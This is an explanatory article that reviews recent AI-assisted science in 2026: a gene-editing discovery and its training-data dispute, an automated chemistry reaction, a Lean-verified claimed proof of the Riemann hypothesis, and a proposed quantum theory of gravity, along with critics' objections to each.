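Yoon and colleagues report transcripts in which the agent reads the DNA and notices the repeats, and they traced this to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it plausible that the agent recognised the pattern from the DNA itself, but it doesn't rule out that something in the training data had made jumbo phages seem worth a closer look. That could even have been a published patent application, since patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing.

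The most direct test would be an independent check of whether the training data contained Mestre's drafts. Anthropic could also repeat the original search with a model trained before Mestre shared the drafts. If that model also found the repeats, his work would not be needed to explain the result.

Mestre has since said, in a CNN report carried by Scripps News, that he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Some evidence supports this. The researchers gave the agents five example enzymes and told them to look for unknown partner genes, which sent them to the DNA right next to the array. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. It seems that the researchers determined what kind of place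 to search and the agent made the observation there.

NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, which reviewed the dispute in October, found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's unpublished work. Because of the dispute, Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools.

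### What a day of searching replaced

Anthropic estimates that the screening would have taken an experienced scientist weeks to months. That seems about right, since spending five minutes on each of the 3,564 candidate families would take about 300 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. Few people would do this for a search that might find nothing. Finkelstein says models are good at quickly pursuing many unproductive paths, where students would get tired or bored.

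An ordinary program could have done the screening even faster, but it would probably have missed ART. Such programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, and those that look for CRISPR arrays are usually designed for much shorter gaps between repeats. Yoon and colleagues argue that a language model's advantage is that it can detect features nobody specified. The 2021 paper on MarsHill supports them to some extent, because the researchers described the region beside the enzyme but apparently didn't recognise the repeats.

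The agent made a small connection between a pattern it noticed in data and a famous system from the same branch of biology. Nothing suggests that it needed knowledge from a distant field, and a specialist who looked at the same stretch of DNA might well have seen the same thing, as Mestre's group did. Most of the benefit came from the agent's ability to look closely in so many places.

It is also one result from one search, and repeating the search ten times would show how often the agents find ART. The agents filed 19 reports, and outsiders cannot yet tell how many of the other 18 describe something real.

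### A carbon–carbon bond in 31 days

The chemistry project began on 2 October 2026 and combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's AI system for planning and analysing experiments in the company's robotic laboratory. The task was to explore promising reagents for a new reaction that could take place in a single container, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

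The system proposed removing a nitrogen atom. If two pieces of a molecule are joined through nitrogen, as in A–N–B, removing it can let the carbon atoms on either side bond directly, giving A–B. Drug makers need many molecules with such carbon–carbon bonds, and joining two pieces through nitrogen is often easier than joining them directly. Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago, among others, had already published ways of removing nitrogen like this in 2021. The system added a particular combination of reagents and steps, in one container.

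Accounts differ on how much of this the researchers had specified. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia reports that they let the system choose a promising direction itself. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026) reports that they asked the system from the start for a way to remove a nitrogen atom. If RBC-Ukraine is right, the researchers had already chosen the most important part of the idea.

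The system produced its idea within three days. On 12 October it took 30 minutes to write a plan for 384 experiments, which chemists checked and corrected. Robots then ran the experiments, but the nitrogen stayed in place in nearly all of them. After further checks, the chemists found that two ingredients present in almost every experiment were incompatible, a problem that neither the AI nor the people who corrected its plan had caught.

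One planned experiment happened to leave out the troublesome ingredient, and it worked. The chemists, again working with Gemini and Maria, replaced that ingredient and changed some other conditions. In the next round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, they ran seven reactions, each in a single container, and six worked.

By 1 November the team had made 52 compounds this way, using a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. Two large commercial catalogues had no exact match for 39 of them, so the reaction can make molecules that chemists can't simply order, though these may still be well known. It is unclear whether the method would work on an industrial scale.

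The team also reported that the AI had misinterpreted some of the papers it cited. An AI system can process a paper in seconds and still misunderstand it, and in a laboratory, researchers may not notice the error until an experiment fails.

R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a similar project that Molecule.one did earlier in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 chose to improve a known reaction that attaches ring-shaped groups to sulfonamides, which are common in drugs. It suggested that mild oxidants would help. Over two rounds and 10,080 reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand and got higher yields in 11. People wrote the prompts, approved the experiments and made minor corrections to the procedures. Here too, the model proposed a useful change within one branch of chemistry.

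### Where the time went

In the chemistry project, the idea took three of the 31 days and the plan took half an hour. If the AI had done both instantly, the project would still have lasted about four weeks. Chemists spent some of that time on checks and discussions, and the rest went into preparing, running and analysing experiments in an already automated laboratory.

The first round also shows a limit of running experiments in parallel. Nearly all 384 reactions shared the same incompatible ingredients, so they mostly repeated a single mistake. A pilot run of a few reactions might have exposed it at a fraction of the cost. Robots can run hundreds of experiments at once, but the second round had to wait because it depended on what the chemists had learned from the first.

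Stan Kamil Jastrzębski, a researcher quoted by RBC-Ukraine, suggests that thousands of autonomous research cycles might one day produce an "alien science" that doesn't follow the usual human path. Running thousands of projects side by side would produce more reactions, but each project would still take weeks. If chemists had to find the fault each time, the projects would also need thousands of teams of chemists.

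The biology project was slower still. Even if Anthropic's group started at the very end of spring, it had existed for about three months when it announced ART, and the search took up about 1% of that time. That period overstates the time spent on the ART experiments, because the group was also setting up a laboratory and working on other things. But the experiments are not finished, and the main question about ART remains unanswered.

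Gustavo Sudre, a neuroimaging and AI researcher at King's College London, says that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Yuval Elani, at Imperial College London, doubts that robots will take over that work soon, because biology involves fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Molecule.one's robots avoided much of this difficulty because they repeated one kind of reaction and the chemists knew which product to look for. With ART, biologists don't yet know what the enzyme acts on or makes, so they have to work out what to test before a robot could help.

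## The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a theory of quantum gravity

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Five days later Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Neither project needed a laboratory. Computers confirmed Alpöge's proof in about a day, but no program can confirm Chandrasekaran's theory.

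The first news reports called Alpöge's proof unverified, which was true at the time. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library wrote in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof. None of the coverage over the following week reports an error. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). That is little evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

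### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann zeta function starts from a sum, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which has a finite value when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers a + bi. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that a is 1/2 at all the remaining zeros.

This matters for prime numbers because every whole number factors into primes in only one way, so the same function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime. Its zeros determine how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of a standard formula that predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion and is off by only 38,262. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below x is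 less than √x·ln(x)/(8π) once x is above a few thousand. For a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. Without a proof of the hypothesis, nobody could guarantee so small an error for numbers too large to check by counting.

### A method borrowed from polynomials

Mathematicians had long since proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. There the hypothesis limits how many solutions certain equations can have. One example is y² = x³ + x + 1, where x and y run from 0 to 100 and the two sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by 101. One would expect about 101 solutions, and the theorem guarantees that the true number differs from 101 by at most 2√101, or about 20.

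Alpöge built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov constructed a helper polynomial for which every solution is a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

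Calculus shows whether a zero repeats. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at 3, so 3 counts twice. Stepanov's proof did not carry over to whole numbers because there is no useful way to differentiate a number like 12.

Alpöge reports that a chain of *theta lifts* can replace the repeated zeros. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. The chain has about √X lifts, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the proof must control, so if X is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts. The useful number of repeats in Stepanov's method is also on the order of the square root of the prime, so √X looks like a natural choice in hindsight, though getting such a long chain to work may have been very hard.

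Reports of Alpöge's four-page note divide the credit between him and Claude differently. According to Hindustan Times, he found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* also credits Claude with suggesting the length. Freedom Bunker says Alpöge guided the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the chain. All three say Claude did much of the later mathematics, and Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". A timeline that Claude compiled covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

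An earlier attempt shows what his direction may have contributed. In the summer, an Anthropic staff member who is not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to try to settle the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second session, it did raise the share of zeros proven to lie where Riemann expected. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the full hypothesis.

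Three months later a specialist with a plan succeeded, apparently by a different route. He may also have used a stronger model, but the announcement did not name the version of Claude, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out. Nobody has said how many approaches failed that autumn.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao saying in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either new mathematics or a connection between two unconnected areas. Alpöge's account partly fits the second description. The analogy between polynomials and whole numbers is old (André Weil compared it to the Rosetta Stone in 1940), and theta lifts are an established tool of number theory. The new part would be using theta lifts to replace Stepanov's repeated zeros,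 a link within a large field that people had been trying to make for decades.

The conditional "would be" is necessary because Alpöge took some of his description from a machine-written summary. He warns in a footnote that his account of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

### What Lean certifies

Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks each step of a proof, can accept a proof of a statement that isn't quite the one mathematicians meant, as Erdős problem 125 showed. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a simpler example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false. Lean accepts that version as a meaningful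 statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because a model could then prove it.

Buzzard also reports that about 38 of the 290 Lean files OpenAI released with its mathematics manuscripts in October don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI had not claimed that they did.

Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof of this kind, eight days before Alpöge's announcement:

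1. **Is the formal statement the right one?** Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the function is infinite there on paper, whereas Lean gives every function a value everywhere.
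2. **Does the code compile?** Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and dozens of other people reported the same.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two separate programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. **Could the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?** Several independently written checkers also accepted it.

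The fourth question is practical. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, showed how a bug could make Lean 4.33.1 display a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. Sutherland compiled Alpöge's files with that version. But Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that nanoda, a checker written in another programming language, accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes. A second checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

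Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the model only operated the checkers, which are ordinary programs. He posted the files so that others can run them without Claude and accept the result without having to trust Alpöge or his employer. This independence matters because Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before the announcement.

The checks also show which functions the result covers. Alpöge says the method proves the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, a name for several statements. Sutherland notes that here it covers only Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function. That is enough to guarantee that Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is fast. A 1967 theorem by Christopher Hooley implies that for infinitely many primes p, the decimal for 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does after six. But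 Hooley's proof assumes the hypothesis for functions outside this family, which Alpöge expects to cover "with more time".

### A correct proof that nobody understands

Alpöge did not release a readable version. He had produced a written draft of more than 250,000 pages but thought it would be inappropriate to post it. A mathematician reading ten pages an hour would need about 12 years of full-time work to finish it. The Lean code runs to 17 million lines, which Understanding AI suggests is probably more than people have ever written in Lean.

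In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge acknowledges presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad was not a neutral observer, because his former student Alessandro Masullo had spent almost 12 years on a different proof without AI. Masullo's unfinished 900-page draft became public on the same day.

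Readers usually have to rely on the author's word for a proof, at least at first, so an author who can't answer questions about it gives them good reason to doubt it. Conrad's complaint is weaker here because the checkers established whether the proof was correct, though others would have to explain why it works.

In 2018, Michael Atiyah, one of the most distinguished mathematicians of his time, presented a five-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone in the field could read it, and Daniel Litt told Gizmodo that it was incorrect or at best far from complete (*Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*). By contrast, Litt says Alpöge's proof is "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

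Whether the new proof counts as insight depends on what people can do with it. They can already use the theorem, for instance to rely on Miller's test without an unproven assumption. The proof is correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it and can't use its method on other problems, so Tao's worry about proofs that nobody understands applies. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile quoted by IBTimes Australia, said that a proof both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics.

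Buzzard was harsher about an earlier project, in which Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the proof. That is fair for a theorem that Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s and that specialists already understood, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis in the same way. If Alpöge's description is even roughly right, the code contains a new method that someone still has to extract.

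There are reasons to expect that someone will. In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance away from where a = 1. The summary of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had unpacked that proof. According to unwire.hk, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft explanation of the methods used in the November proof.

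The Lean code should help, because it records which earlier results each step uses, so a reader can start with the main steps and leave the rest for later. Much of the length may be routine detail or detours that a person would cut, but a short version may not exist. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, still depends on large computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that the referees spent four years on the proof and ended up 99% certain. Hales then spent more than a decade having a machine check the whole argument.

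### A theory of gravity built on light cones

In Einstein's general relativity, gravity is the curvature of space and time. Physicists can apply quantum mechanics to small ripples in a fixed spacetime, and they call the smallest units of these ripples gravitons. But more precise calculations produce infinities. In theories of the other forces, physicists can absorb such infinities into a few measured constants. With gravity, each further level of precision requires new constants, so the theory loses its power to predict.

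Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, does not fix a spacetime in advance. He works with a *causal diamond*, which contains every place and time that a signal from one event could reach and still get from there to a chosen later event. Its boundary consists of two light cones, one spreading out from the first event and the other closing in on the second. His preprint, about 80 pages long, proceeds roughly as follows:

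1. Einstein's equations restrict what the gravitational field can be on the two cones. Chandrasekaran solves these restrictions using classical physics, which leaves only quantities that can vary independently.
2. He turns these into quantum quantities by the usual rule. A position q and its momentum p, for example, become quantities for which qp and pq differ by iħ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
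3. He uses them to build the possible quantum states of the diamond.
4. He joins neighbouring diamonds by matching their states on the shared boundary and summing over all of them, and in this way covers larger regions.

As a test, Chandrasekaran calculates the probability amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and disappear. His answer is finite, although the usual method, which first expands in powers of Newton's constant G, gives infinity. A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. The integral of 1/(x(1 + gx)) from x = 1 to infinity is ln(1 + 1/g), which is finite for any positive g. If the integrand is first expanded in powers of g, the leading term is 1/x, whose integral over the same range is infinite. So the method of approximation can produce an infinity, and Chandrasekaran claims that this happens with gravity.

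He also claims that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent states. He measures the size by following a light ray from near the first event to the edge where the cones meet, using the distance it has travelled as a clock. Gravitational waves distort the cone and change the reading, so limiting the reading also limits the gravitational radiation the diamond can contain. In a two-dimensional toy model without such waves, he finds infinitely many states. From the four-dimensional theory he derives the known formula for a black hole's entropy, a quarter of its surface area in suitable units, and a small correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. At large scales he recovers Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

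Any such theory must recover known results, but this is a weaker test than predicting something new, because the author and the model were working toward answers that were already known.

The ingredients come from several lines of research on quantum theory and gravity, including older work on light cones as starting data, descriptions of a region by quantities on its edge, and a way of defining quantum observables without first choosing a state. Specialists in one don't necessarily know the others well, but all are theoretical physics, so combining them is a smaller jump than the jump in BootLoops from Feynman diagrams to evolutionary trees.

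Chandrasekaran says he used about 400 million tokens over several months, or around 5 million per page of the preprint, and OpenAI provided the computing. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that in an earlier project he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged which answers mattered, while AI agents did calculations, tried alternatives and revised arguments. He also said that it takes human judgement to tell whether a result is legitimate, especially when formal tools can't verify it.

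### The critics' objections

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the preprint does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He also had Claude review it, and the review listed more than ten problems. Such a list is a useful guide for a reader, but it doesn't establish that the preprint is wrong, since models also raise mistaken objections. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim supports a rival theory.

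The most specific objections come from an unnamed critic in iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026). In general relativity, the laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic objects that Chandrasekaran assumes his quantum theory keeps this symmetry, and that he does not show that any consistent theory has all the properties he assumes. If the critic is right, this is a serious gap, because a classical theory's symmetries sometimes fail in its quantum version. Chandrasekaran uses the symmetry to derive the finite number of states, so that result would also be in doubt.

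The critic also says that solving the restrictions classically may not lead to a single quantum theory. In classical physics qp and pq are equal, so classical equations can't determine which order to use in the quantum theory, and different choices can give different predictions.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed the preprint as worthless and as publicity for OpenAI. According to Rzeczpospolita, he argued that he has seen thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity and that none held up. That is a good reason to expect this one to fail, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the preprint.

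Woit does not dismiss all physics done with AI. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, written in October, he discussed with interest a preprint by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who had used GPT-6 Astra to extend a 1998 method for defining certain particle theories on a grid. Craig was working outside his usual area, on a problem with a precise mathematical statement, and he had Astra run checks, including some in Lean. Woit added that he had not followed the paper in detail.

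The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objected that Chandrasekaran's preprint offers no testable hypothesis and overlaps with published ideas. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was more impressed by the amount of work, which he thinks would have taken years before AI. The two views are compatible and resemble what specialists said about BootLoops, where Claude could do a large calculation without knowing whether it was the one that mattered. None of the news reports quotes Chandrasekaran replying to his critics.

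Lean could in principle settle some of the mathematical parts of the dispute. Someone would first have to define every object in the preprint precisely and replace any informal steps with proofs. Xataka reports that one of these steps is described in a footnote as heuristic, and that the existence of states inside the diamond depends on it. Other physicists can recalculate the graviton result by hand.

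Even a flawless derivation wouldn't show that the theory describes nature. The preprint covers only space without matter, and Xataka notes that it predicts nothing measurable today. For example, a black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ in natural units, and the preprint's correction would change that number by a few hundred at most.
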